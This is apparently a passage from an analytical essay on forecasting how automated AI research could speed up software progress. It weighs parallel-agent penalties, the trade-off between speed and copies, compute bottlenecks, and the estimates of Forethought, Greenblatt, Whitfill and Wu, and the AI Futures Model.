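*AIRA_2* (2026) has a more relevant design, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 agents working for up to 72 hours and one formula for the effects of both the number of agents and time. We could use such a formula to calculate how much extra time a second agent is worth. However, the paper measures performance as a percentile rank, and the formula assumes that this rank approaches 100 as either agents or time increase, so some of the diminishing returns come from the scale itself. Research progress in a takeoff model has no such maximum, or at least not one that a handful of agents would get close to.

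### Companies that run thousands of agents

AI companies already use far more agents than any of these experiments did. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This suggests that very large groups can do useful work on a hard problem. We can't estimate λ from it, though, because we don't know how long 1,000 agents would have taken.

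Anthropic's experience could suggest a much harsher penalty. In September 2026 the company reported running about 30,000 agents at once, but it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. If, for illustration, it had 1,000 human researchers and each agent was as useful as one of them, the agents would have increased its research workforce 31-fold. At λ = 0.4 this would make progress about four times as fast, and a less than twofold speed-up would put λ below 0.2.

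That calculation fails because the agents aren't equivalent to extra human researchers. Many may be doing routine work or waiting for a person to check their output. If they can do only some of a research project's tasks, the rest will still get done only as fast as people can do them, however many agents there are. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only the overall shares. We would also need to know what progress would have been without the agents. If ideas were getting harder to find, an unchanged pace could already reflect a substantial contribution from AI.

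To measure λ, a company could randomly assign groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 agents to projects that agents can do without human help, keeping the model and the experiment compute for each project the same. It could then compare how long the groups took to reach the same result and check whether the exponent stays constant as the groups get larger.

### Whether human evidence applies to copies

Some causes of diminishing returns among human researchers don't apply to AI copies. When a company hires quickly, its new researchers may be less capable than the existing ones, but the thousandth copy of an AI is as capable as the first. Copies in one company can also share everything they know. In the experiment by Zarov and colleagues, each agent could read a full record of what any teammate had done, which few human colleagues could tolerate. These advantages suggest a higher λ for AI than for people.

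On the other hand, copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred copies may all miss the same idea. A hundred human researchers are less likely to, because they have different educations and different hunches about what to try.

We can add this to the model of independent attempts. If a fraction ρ of the variance in scores comes from something that all the copies share, only the remainder differs between them. The expected best score becomes approximately

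μ + σ · √((1 − ρ) · 2 ln N)

If three-quarters of the variance is shared, the gain from running many copies is half as large as it would be if none were. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of ρ, the shared fraction, for AI research, and it probably differs a lot between problems.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily gain more from parallel work. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highly but gave similar results each time, so extra runs added little. A weaker model whose results varied more gained more. For the same money, teams of the weaker model beat five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks.

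If every copy reads the same notes, none has to repeat a failed experiment, but the copies are more likely to settle on the same approach. This may be why ten separate teams did better than one team of a hundred. To get more variety, a company could keep its teams apart, give them different instructions, or use several different models. But separate teams will repeat some of each other's work, and if the company's best model is far ahead of the others, using several means giving some of the research to weaker models.

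## Converting faster thinking into faster progress

A company can use the same chips to run more copies of an AI researcher or fewer copies at a higher speed. Forethought includes a separate term for speed in its estimate of the initial speed-up, the factor by which software progress quickens when AI first takes over all AI research.

The estimate concerns a system that Forethought calls ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). Full automation could mean very different amounts of labour, since a company might replace each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones. Forethought therefore stipulates, rather than forecasts, that 30 equally capable AI researchers replace each human one and that each thinks 30 times as fast. Together they supply 900 times as much research labour.

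### The calculation for ASARA

The calculation uses the copies-only form of the equation, which applies λ to the number of copies and to nothing else. If N is the number of copies per human researcher and s is the serial speed multiplier, then

labour = N^λ · s

speed-up = labour^α = N^(λα) · s^α

Forethought sets λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, which gives the answer in three steps:

1. Thirty times as many researchers make progress 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8 times as fast.
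2. Thirty times the speed makes it 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5 times as fast.
3. The two effects multiply, so progress becomes about 15 times as fast.

(The paper prints the exponent in the first step as α to the power λ, which would give 9.4. The 2.8 it reports comes from multiplying them.)

Both effects are much smaller than 30 because labour has only half the weight. Copies also lose more to the parallel penalty, so the split between copies and speed matters even when total labour stays the same. The table keeps total labour at 900 times the human level.

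| Copies per human researcher | Speed of each copy | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 7.7 times |
| 90 | 10 | 12 times |
| 30 | 30 | 15 times |
| 9 | 100 | 19 times |
| 1 | 900 | 30 times |

With λ = 0.4, the all-copies case would fall to 3.9 and the all-speed case would stay at 30.

We can also write the rule in terms of total labour, T = N · s. Substituting T/s for N gives

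labour = T^λ · s^(1−λ)

Greenblatt uses this version with λ = 0.7 in *Appendix*, a comment on how better algorithms translate into research labour. He multiplies it by a third factor for the useful work the AI does per token, the unit of text that a language model generates. With total labour and productivity fixed, doubling the speed multiplies effective labour by 2^0.3, an increase of about 23%.

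The exchange rate between speed and copies follows from the first formula. Doubling s doubles labour. To double labour by adding copies instead, a company needs k times as many, where k^λ = 2, so k = 2^(1/λ). The labour exponent α cancels out because it applies equally to speed and copies.

| λ | Copies needed to match twice the speed | To match 10 times the speed | To match 30 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
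| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 130 times |
| 0.6 | 3.2 times | 46 times | 290 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 320 times | 4,900 times |

At λ = 0.6, a company whose AI researchers worked at human speed would need about 8,700 of them per human researcher to match ASARA, which is nearly ten times ASARA's total labour. A company can also use the exchange rate to decide how much chip capacity to give up for speed. At the same λ, doubling the speed is worthwhile as long as each fast copy uses less than 3.2 times as much capacity as a normal one.

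### Whether speed escapes the penalty

All of these figures depend on giving speed an exponent of 1 in the labour term. A faster researcher doesn't duplicate any work, but twice the thinking isn't necessarily worth twice as much.

No human data can test how faster thinking affects research progress, because companies can't hire people who think 30 times as fast. The closest substitutes are longer working hours and more calendar time. Longer hours might double a person's output at most, and people get tired. An extra year also gives a team new experiments, better chips and other people's discoveries, so we can't separate the value of the additional thinking.

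The exponent on speed might be below 1 because researchers could run out of useful things to think about before the next result arrives. Agents in Wang and colleagues' machine-learning task gained almost nothing from twice the working time, which is a small piece of evidence for this. If the exponent were 0.8, faster thinking would multiply the rate of progress by 3.9 instead of 5.5, and ASARA's total would drop from 15 to about 11. If it were 0.6, the same as for copies, the total would be 7.7 and the split between speed and copies wouldn't matter.

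It's also not obvious what should count as speed. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that AI researchers would work at 50 times human speed at around the point of full automation. He gets there by multiplying four factors:

- 3 for working around the clock
- 5 for faster thinking
- 2 for better coordination
- 2 for adjusting how much computing power each step gets, or handing parts of the work to a cheaper and faster model

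The product is 60, which he rounds down. Only a factor of 5 comes directly from faster thinking. Better coordination could equally justify raising λ, and a modeller who includes it in both places will count it twice.

### Counting later gains in copies

After the initial jump, Forethought's simulation stops tracking copies and speed separately and measures every gain in equivalent copies. Gains in speed are easy to convert if we accept the exchange rate between speed and copies, but gains in ability are harder because someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers are worth one slightly better one.

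Forethought considers a company that uses a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this would be worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought uses 2, which doubles its starting estimate of r, the returns to software research, from 1.4 to 2.8. Also accounting for improvements after a model's main training, some of which let it think faster, raises r to about 4. Several downward adjustments then bring it to 1.2.

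As a check, Forethought estimates r from improvements in running costs alone. It gets a value between 1 and 2, without applying all of the same downward adjustments. So even if we ignore ability, progress could still accelerate, though we would have less reason to expect it.

Speed will probably account for only a small part of the later gains. A language model's layers have to run one after another, which limits how quickly it can produce each token. In *Appendix*, Greenblatt estimates that speed rises with roughly the cube root of a cut in running costs, so an eightfold cut would let a company run four times as many copies at twice the speed. With λ = 0.7, its effective labour would rise about 5.3-fold.

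Greenblatt also guesses that doubling algorithmic efficiency takes about as much effort as cutting running costs 2.4-fold. Together, these assumptions make research labour grow exactly in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, which he calls a coincidence. The 2.4 comes from raising 2 to the power of 1.25, an exponent he is unsure about. He considers exponents from 0.5 to 2 plausible, and across that range doubling algorithmic efficiency would multiply labour by 1.3 to 3.

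In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt applies similar reasoning to much larger gains. He guesses that each tenfold rise in effective compute could give a company three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and considerably more capable. After six such rises, a millionfold increase in total, the company would have about 1,000 times as many copies thinking about 4 times as fast. If it began with the equivalent of 20,000 researchers at 50 times human speed, it would end with 20 million at 200 times human speed. Greenblatt describes the post as more speculative than his usual work and this split as one of many possible choices.

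With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5 in the formula, the copies would make research 7.9 times as fast and the speed would double that, for a total of about 16 times, before allowing for ability or for ideas getting harder to find. In Forethought's unit, the copies are worth 10 doublings of software and the speed about 3. But a millionfold rise in effective compute is 20 doublings. At two software doublings for each of those, the total should be about 40, so greater ability would have to supply the other 27. After the initial jump, the forecast therefore depends more on the exchange rate for ability than on the one for speed, even though there is less evidence for the ability rate.

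### What AI researchers expected

Forethought compares its figure of 15 with several other estimates. Two come from its *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Each researcher imagined that 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, had joined their company. They first estimated how much sooner one of their own past projects would have finished, then how long it would take to make several years' worth of ordinary AI progress.

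| Researcher | Past project | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps much more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 times |

The geometric mean for overall progress was 5. Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress, so it doubles this to get a software speed-up of 10. (If compute kept contributing its usual half, as it did in the scenario, the figure would be 9.)

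The researchers also estimated the gains from particular improvements, such as bug-free experiments, better experimental design, smaller experiments and better use of staff and chips. These answers were higher, with a geometric mean of 14, or 28 for software alone. They may overlap. One researcher pointed out that a "bug" could include running an experiment to answer a misguided question, which is also a failure of experimental design. Most of the individual estimates covered only the experimental part of a project, so multiplying them would overstate how much sooner the whole project would finish.

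The researchers disagreed widely about how much better allocation of resources would help. Researcher 3 thought it could speed up a project by a factor of 10 to 100, while researcher 4 thought it didn't matter very much. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress to go ten times as fast, but ten years of progress to go only about three times as fast. Researcher 1 instead expected the speed-up to grow over longer periods.

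Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The scenario also favored fast progress, because the AI copies ran on extra chips and the company's other computing power kept growing. Because every interviewee considered copies and speed together, their answers don't show whether 30 times the speed is really worth twice as much as 30 times the copies. However, one interviewee worried that extra researchers would create work for one another, such as reviewing each other's code.

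Forethought's comparison also includes a figure of 21, based on interviews about working with less compute, and two estimates from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. *AI 2027* estimated a speed-up of 5 for a "superhuman coder" and 417 for a "superhuman AI researcher". The coder matches the best human programmers but has weaker judgement about what to research. Forethought thinks ASARA is probably closer to the coder. The superhuman researcher would be as numerous and fast as ASARA, but each copy would match the best human researcher instead of an ordinary one. If both estimates are roughly right, the ability of each copy could matter more than whether there are more copies or faster ones.

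### A company with slower employees

Another approach is to imagine an AI company with a thirtieth of its current staff, all thinking a thirtieth as fast. Someone who expects that company to make very little progress should, other things being equal, expect a lot from adding researchers and speeding up their thinking.

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* develops this argument with three imaginary companies. All three use the same total computing power, measured here in Nvidia's H100 chips.

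| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, after rapid hiring | Among the 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The working times represent differences in speed. AutomatedCorp's employees do 50 years of work in one calendar year, whereas SlowCorp's do only a week's worth. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any advantage from running a training job for years, since the chips in the real case would not have that extra time.

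Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar or larger, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is a 20-fold speedup. They allow for a harsher parallel penalty at large scale by increasing the staff fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp but fiftyfold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. This roughly equals lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.3, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3.

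The formula for ASARA gives similar results. With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, and leaving ability aside, NormalCorp would progress about 11 times as fast as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 23 times as fast as NormalCorp. Speed contributes a factor of 7 in both cases. But these results don't independently support the thought experiment, because a formula with constant exponents assumes that a fiftyfold gain in speed has the same effect at any starting speed.

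The symmetry could fail if, for example, AI companies have already found a good balance between labour and compute. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the wheat crop, but one with a hundred times as much would gain very little, and AI research might be similar. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this. Computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, without any sign that research works only within a narrow range. Companies have also never been able to buy faster employees, so they can't have chosen the current speed because it was the best one.

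Greenblatt and Lifland also describe aliens who think a fiftieth as fast as humans and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. For these aliens, automating research would be much like our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, which we can see would help a lot. If the aliens would be wrong to assume that extra speed had just stopped being useful, we need a specific reason to assume it about ourselves. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that a good enough understanding of AI research could supply such a reason, but doubt that anyone could be confident in it without experiments that vary the amount of labour.

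Readers on the LessWrong forum raised several objections to *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, including that research methods adapt to circumstances. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and current methods would waste most of them. If researchers had always been that scarce, people would have automated much more of the routine testing. Part of SlowCorp's slowness therefore comes from using today's methods in an unfamiliar setting, and that part has no counterpart when labour becomes abundant. This seems a good reason to think that the tenfold guess is too high as a guide to AutomatedCorp, though the commenter who raised the objection couldn't say by how much.

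Another reader argued that research is limited by the number of experiments it can run near the scale of the largest models, not by total computing power. That number may have hardly grown since 2012, because the largest models have grown along with the compute supply. If so, the growth in compute doesn't show that research can cope with a shortage of it. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many more experiments close to that size, giving up perhaps four years' worth of algorithmic progress. The reader found this plausible, but doubted that experiments on models as small as GPT-2 could have led to today's reasoning models.

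Other replies questioned the value of parallel work and of speed. One reader expected 10 to be more likely than 20, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt answered that even with λ = 0.4, fifty times the staff would be worth a fivefold gain in speed, and that AutomatedCorp also has a fiftyfold gain in speed. His answer makes the case depend mostly on the value of speed, but another reader tentatively expected steeply diminishing returns to spending longer on designing each experiment.

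### Why the median is 8

Forethought's main simulation draws the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32 instead of using 15. Each doubling in the range is equally likely, so the median is 8, and about a quarter of the draws are above 15. The initial speed-up affects how long each stage takes, but not whether progress accelerates afterwards. With a speed-up of 15, each stage would take about half as long as with 8.

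Forethought set the median below most of the estimates because it thought its methods might be too aggressive. AI systems that fall short of full automation would already have sped up research and found many of the easier improvements before ASARA arrived. If ASARA would make progress 30 times as fast, for example, earlier systems might already have made it 10 times as fast.

Forethought doesn't calculate how much this should lower the estimate, but its equation gives a rough idea. The speed-up is relative to the pace in 2020–2024, so help from earlier AI systems reduces it only by making the remaining improvements harder to find. With β = 0.25, each doubling of software slows later progress by about 16%, so between three and four extra doublings would lower the estimate from 15 to 8. At one doubling every three months, that is a little under a year of additional software progress before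 full automation.

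## Adding a term for experiment compute

Forethought's speed-up of 15 depends on a formula in which extra labour keeps helping however scarce experiment compute becomes. Other formulas limit how much labour alone can speed up progress. With some parameter values in those formulas, fully automating research would only double the pace of progress.

### The formulas and their ceilings

Let L be research labour and C experiment compute, each as a multiple of its level today. Modellers have three main ways to combine them into research input, R:

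| Formula | Research input | Most that extra labour can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | L^α · C^(1−α) | No limit |
| CES (constant elasticity of substitution) | (w · C^ρ + (1−w) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ) | w^(1/ρ) times today's pace, if ρ is below 0 |
| Strict proportions | The smaller of L and C | Nothing |

In the CES function, w is the weight on compute and ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The function approaches Cobb-Douglas with α = 1 − w as ρ approaches 0, and fixed proportions as ρ becomes very negative.

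If C stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit, so the pace of research approaches a ceiling of w^(1/ρ). The table shows the pace of research at w = 0.5, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. After the parallel penalty, ASARA supplies about 231 times as much labour as today's researchers.

| ρ | σ | Ten times the labour | ASARA | Unlimited labour |
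|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 times | 15 times | No limit |
| −0.155 | 0.87 | 2.9 times | 8.7 times | About 87 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 times | 3.5 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

With ten times the labour, Cobb-Douglas and ρ = −0.155 give almost the same answer, so it would be hard to tell them apart using data from companies that grew by normal amounts. A ceiling of 87 has little practical effect, because labour would have to grow more than a millionfold to get halfway there. At ρ = −1, ASARA alone almost reaches the ceiling.

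The weight on compute, w, matters more as ρ gets closer to zero. At ρ = −0.155, raising w from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 87 to 10, while lowering it to 0.3 raises the ceiling to about 2,400. The table applies the λ penalty only to copies. If λ = 0.6 applies to labour and compute together, the ceilings of 2, 4 and 87 fall to 1.5, 2.3 and about 15.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies for a software intelligence explosion. They apply λ to labour and compute together and hold the chips fixed. In the notation used here, software progress accelerates without limit under these conditions:

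- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β.
- If σ equals 1, λα must exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that improvements get easier to find as software gets better.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

These conditions concern the very long run, and progress can still accelerate a good deal before slowing if σ is slightly below 1. Suppose λ = 0.6, w = 0.5 and ρ = −0.155. If β is 0.12, progress would keep accelerating until AI labour had grown about 7,700-fold, but with Forethought's median β of 0.25, it would start to slow after a ninefold increase. So we can't infer how far an explosion would go from the sign of ρ without also knowing β.

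### Evidence from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over those years. Companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee if compute can easily replace labour, and kept that ratio nearly constant if it can't.

Assuming that each company chose the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wanted to do, the relationship is

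ln(C/L) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

At σ = 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use about 2% more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated this slope from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list for the four companies add up to only 25. They allowed for permanent differences between companies and got σ = 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. With equal weights, ASARA would then make research about 79 times as fast.

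Their second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. The change matters because the largest models have grown so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. Adding training compute to the regression gives σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that the inputs must be used in strict proportions.

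The 95% intervals for the two results don't overlap, even with the larger of the standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report for each. They run from about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and up to about 0.7 for the second. Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate.

The figures for research compute are the weakest. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor wouldn't affect σ. But if the actual ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

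If the ratio and x are both fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant, so strict proportions would predict a constant number of staff too. But by Whitfill and Wu's figures, headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the regression's close fit (an R² of 0.98) isn't much evidence for it.

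The other data have problems too. The staff counts include people who don't do research. Many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu partly guessed which chips each company was using. Wages and hiring can also influence each other, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prices.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. Apart from the quality of the data, they say, it is still unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute, and the choice between the two versions depends on whether it does.

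### Asking researchers about working with less compute

A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast, on the same chips, has a thirtieth of the compute for each day of thinking. So we can estimate the value of speed by asking how well researchers would work with much less compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the research supplement to *AI 2027*, do this in five steps:

1. Six AI safety researchers answered an informal poll about working with a tenth of their current compute. The median answer was that they would progress 0.6 times as fast, or 40% slower. Answers ranged from 0.2 to 1.
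2. Research at leading AI companies probably depends more on compute than safety research does, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered 0.6 to 0.4.
3. They extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, and got 0.22.
4. Researchers who think 30 times as fast, but get 22% as much done per day of thinking, progress about 7 times as fast.
5. Having 30 times as many of them adds a factor of 3, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6. This number comes from brainstorming about what the extra researchers could do.

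Multiplying 7 by 3 gives the 21 in Forethought's comparison of speed-up estimates. Forethought describes the source as interviews and mentions the 40%, but the result depends heavily on the adjustment in the second step. Without that adjustment, the same method gives about 42.

Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the 21 by 2.5 because their AI researchers would all be as good as the best human, then roughly halved the result because copies of one model would share blind spots, which gave them 26. ASARA's copies are only as good as the researchers they replace, so it makes sense for Forethought to leave out the 2.5. But ASARA's copies would probably share blind spots too, and halving the 21 for that reason would reduce it to about 10.

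Although the totals differ, the numbers behind this estimate are also similar to those behind Forethought's 15. Working at 22% of the normal pace with a thirtieth of the compute corresponds to a Cobb-Douglas weight on compute of about 0.45, close to Forethought's 0.5. The factors of 7 for speed and 3 for copies are close to Forethought's 5.5 and 2.8.

The poll's median answer for ten times as much compute was a speed-up of only 1.18. In Cobb-Douglas, a tenfold increase should speed up work by the same factor that a tenfold cut slows it, about 1.67 here. The lopsided answers look more like a CES function with σ below 1. Taken literally, they imply a σ of about 0.64, a weight on compute of about 0.12 and a ceiling of about 39 times today's pace. These estimates are too precise for a poll of six people who were guessing about their own work, not a whole company's. In a separate Twitter poll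 of 185 people, the median for ten times the compute was higher, towards the top of a range from 1.2 to 2.

### Weighting inputs by their share of spending

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for the past. They measure growth in research effort by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of research spending:

growth in research effort = (staff share × staff growth) + (experiment share × growth in experiment compute) + (inference share × growth in inference compute)

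Suppose a company spends 40% of its research budget on staff and 60% on experiment compute. If it has divided its budget well, an extra dollar adds the same amount of progress whether it goes to staff or compute. A 1% increase in staff then raises research effort by 0.4%, and a 1% increase in compute raises it by 0.6%. So if staff grew 10% and compute 20%, research effort grew about 16%. If the company hasn't divided its budget well, the shares still reflect how valuable it believed each input was.

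*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses similar reasoning for research in general. US data suggest that labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending, so the paper suggests a Cobb-Douglas weight of 0.7 on cognitive labour and 0.3 on physical labour and equipment. AI research probably depends more on equipment than research in general does.

Spending shares give the weights only for today's mix of inputs. If σ is below 1, the weight on labour falls as AI makes labour abundant. A weight of 0.5 would drop to about 0.3 after ASARA arrives if ρ = −0.155, and to less than 0.01 if ρ = −1. A forecast therefore needs a value for σ as well.

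In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues take staff and experiment compute to be tripling each year, so the average of the two also triples, whatever their shares. Algorithmic efficiency has also tripled each year, so the returns to research effort are 1. This calculation leaves out inference compute, which they assume is still a small part of spending. However, they note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding inference's share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months.

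They could find no data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research. The figures they found for the other inputs don't quite measure the right things. Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, but this doesn't cover staff costs. The estimate also seems hard to reconcile with a research budget a third the size of the training budget, although the two sources may define research differently. Published staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Figures for total research spending over time would help if companies published them, but someone would also have to build a price index, because compute gets rapidly cheaper while wages don't.

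The forecast depends heavily on the missing inference share. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the effect of better AI on research effort is the inference share multiplied by the value of greater capability relative to more inference compute. Older estimates put that value at 0.15 to 0.3 per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At those values, inference would have to take up between half and all of research spending to reach the 15% gain per point that self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues caution that these estimates are out of date and combine two studies with different tasks.

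One proposal for estimating σ is to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps using AI labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Under Cobb-Douglas, where σ is 1, the speed-ups from doubling each input separately multiply to exactly the speed-up from doubling both, but if σ is below 1, their product is smaller.

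But the shortfall would be small. With w = 0.5 and no parallel penalty, doubling both inputs doubles the pace in every formula. Multiplying the speed-ups from doubling each input separately gives 1.78 at ρ = −1 and 1.96 at ρ = −0.155. No manager could answer precisely enough to tell 1.96 from 2, so questions about tenfold or hundredfold changes would be more useful, though they would require more imagination.

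### Whether researchers could make do with smaller experiments

Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calls the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to expecting such an explosion. Davidson and others have answered that better researchers would need less compute for each discovery. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that researchers are already learning to get more out of the same chips, since about half of the progress in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms.

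Kokotajlo and Lifland describe how this might work in a company whose AI can do all the coding but still leaves the choice of experiments to people. They estimate a separate gain from each change:

| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Giving the best project most of the chips when it needs them | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute, by catching bugs beforehand and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 times |
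| Testing more things in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The first change works because coding would no longer delay the best project. At present, a project that went from 20% of the company's chips to all of them might go only 1.5 times as fast, since the chips would often sit idle while someone wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the project could go about five times as fast. Combining the five effects gives 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5.

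It's easy to get carried away with such lists, because the gains can overlap. The same method produced the figure of 417 for superhuman AI researchers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high. They settled on 25 instead, based mainly on surveys. (They have since published a newer model, the AI Futures Model, with its own compute term.)

Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Forethought's earlier paper argued, at least if the company keeps testing ideas on models of the same ability. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if experiments have to be close to the frontier to be informative, better algorithms don't increase the number a company can run, because they improve the frontier model and the experiments in the same proportion. With a fixed stock of chips, the company can then run more experiments only if it uses less of its compute for training or if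 x rises, meaning that researchers get better at learning from small experiments.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about x. A constant x does not affect Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers could keep raising x, they would in effect be producing their own experiments, and needing labour and experiments in strict proportions would no longer imply a fixed ceiling. Nobody has measured whether x has risen in the past.

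Forethought argues that if near-frontier experiments are the ones that matter, and their number hasn't really increased, then past software progress happened without more of them, so fixing the stock of chips would slow progress less than it seems. It adds that experiments are much less of a limit on improvements made after a model's main training. Partly for these reasons, it lowers r only from 4 to 3.

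*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) treats growth in compute as a major cause of past progress. It uses annual growth rates of about 0.85 for research labour, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for algorithms. If we ignore compute, r is about 1.3. With a Cobb-Douglas weight of two-thirds on compute, total research input grew at about 1.15, so its returns are a little under 1. In an explosion on fixed chips, only labour, which has the remaining one-third weight, would keep growing, and this reduces the returns to about 0.3.

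Forethought's weights also imply a larger cut to r than it made. If labour and compute have equal weight and grew at Ho and Whitfill's rates, r should fall from 4 to about 1.6 rather than to 3, and Forethought's remaining downward adjustments would then take it below 1. To keep r above 1, Forethought has to rely on the argument that extra compute didn't lead to more of the experiments that mattered. But that would mean labour grew while the number of near-frontier experiments stayed fixed, and past progress could then have been steady only if labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, at least over the range seen so far.

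Some evidence suggests that small experiments miss a good deal of algorithmic progress because some improvements show up only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale.

In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues sketch, better algorithms stop helping once they need more compute than is available for training. A company with a fixed number of chips could then double its number of AI researchers and find excellent algorithms, but have too little compute to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers developed algorithms for large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms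 that work well at a fixed scale, and the past record may be a poor guide to how many they would find.

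## Working through a full model: the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model combines a CES function, a difficulty exponent and a penalty on parallel labour in a single forecast, and adds a term for how well researchers choose their experiments. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues released it in December 2025 to replace the model behind *AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the forecast into three stages and uses the same equations for all of them. In the first, AI takes over a company's coding, until a system called an Automated Coder can replace the whole coding staff. In the second, AI improves at research taste, the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research and keeps getting better at it.

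### From coding labour to software progress

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR (an organization that measures what AI systems can do), talked to the authors and then summarized the equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum edition of the same announcement. In the notation used here, and leaving out constants that only set units, they amount to five steps:

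1. Labour on each coding task = human coders + η · (chips running AI coders)
2. Coding labour: L = (average of (labour on each task)^−2)^(−1/2)
3. Serial coding labour = L^0.5
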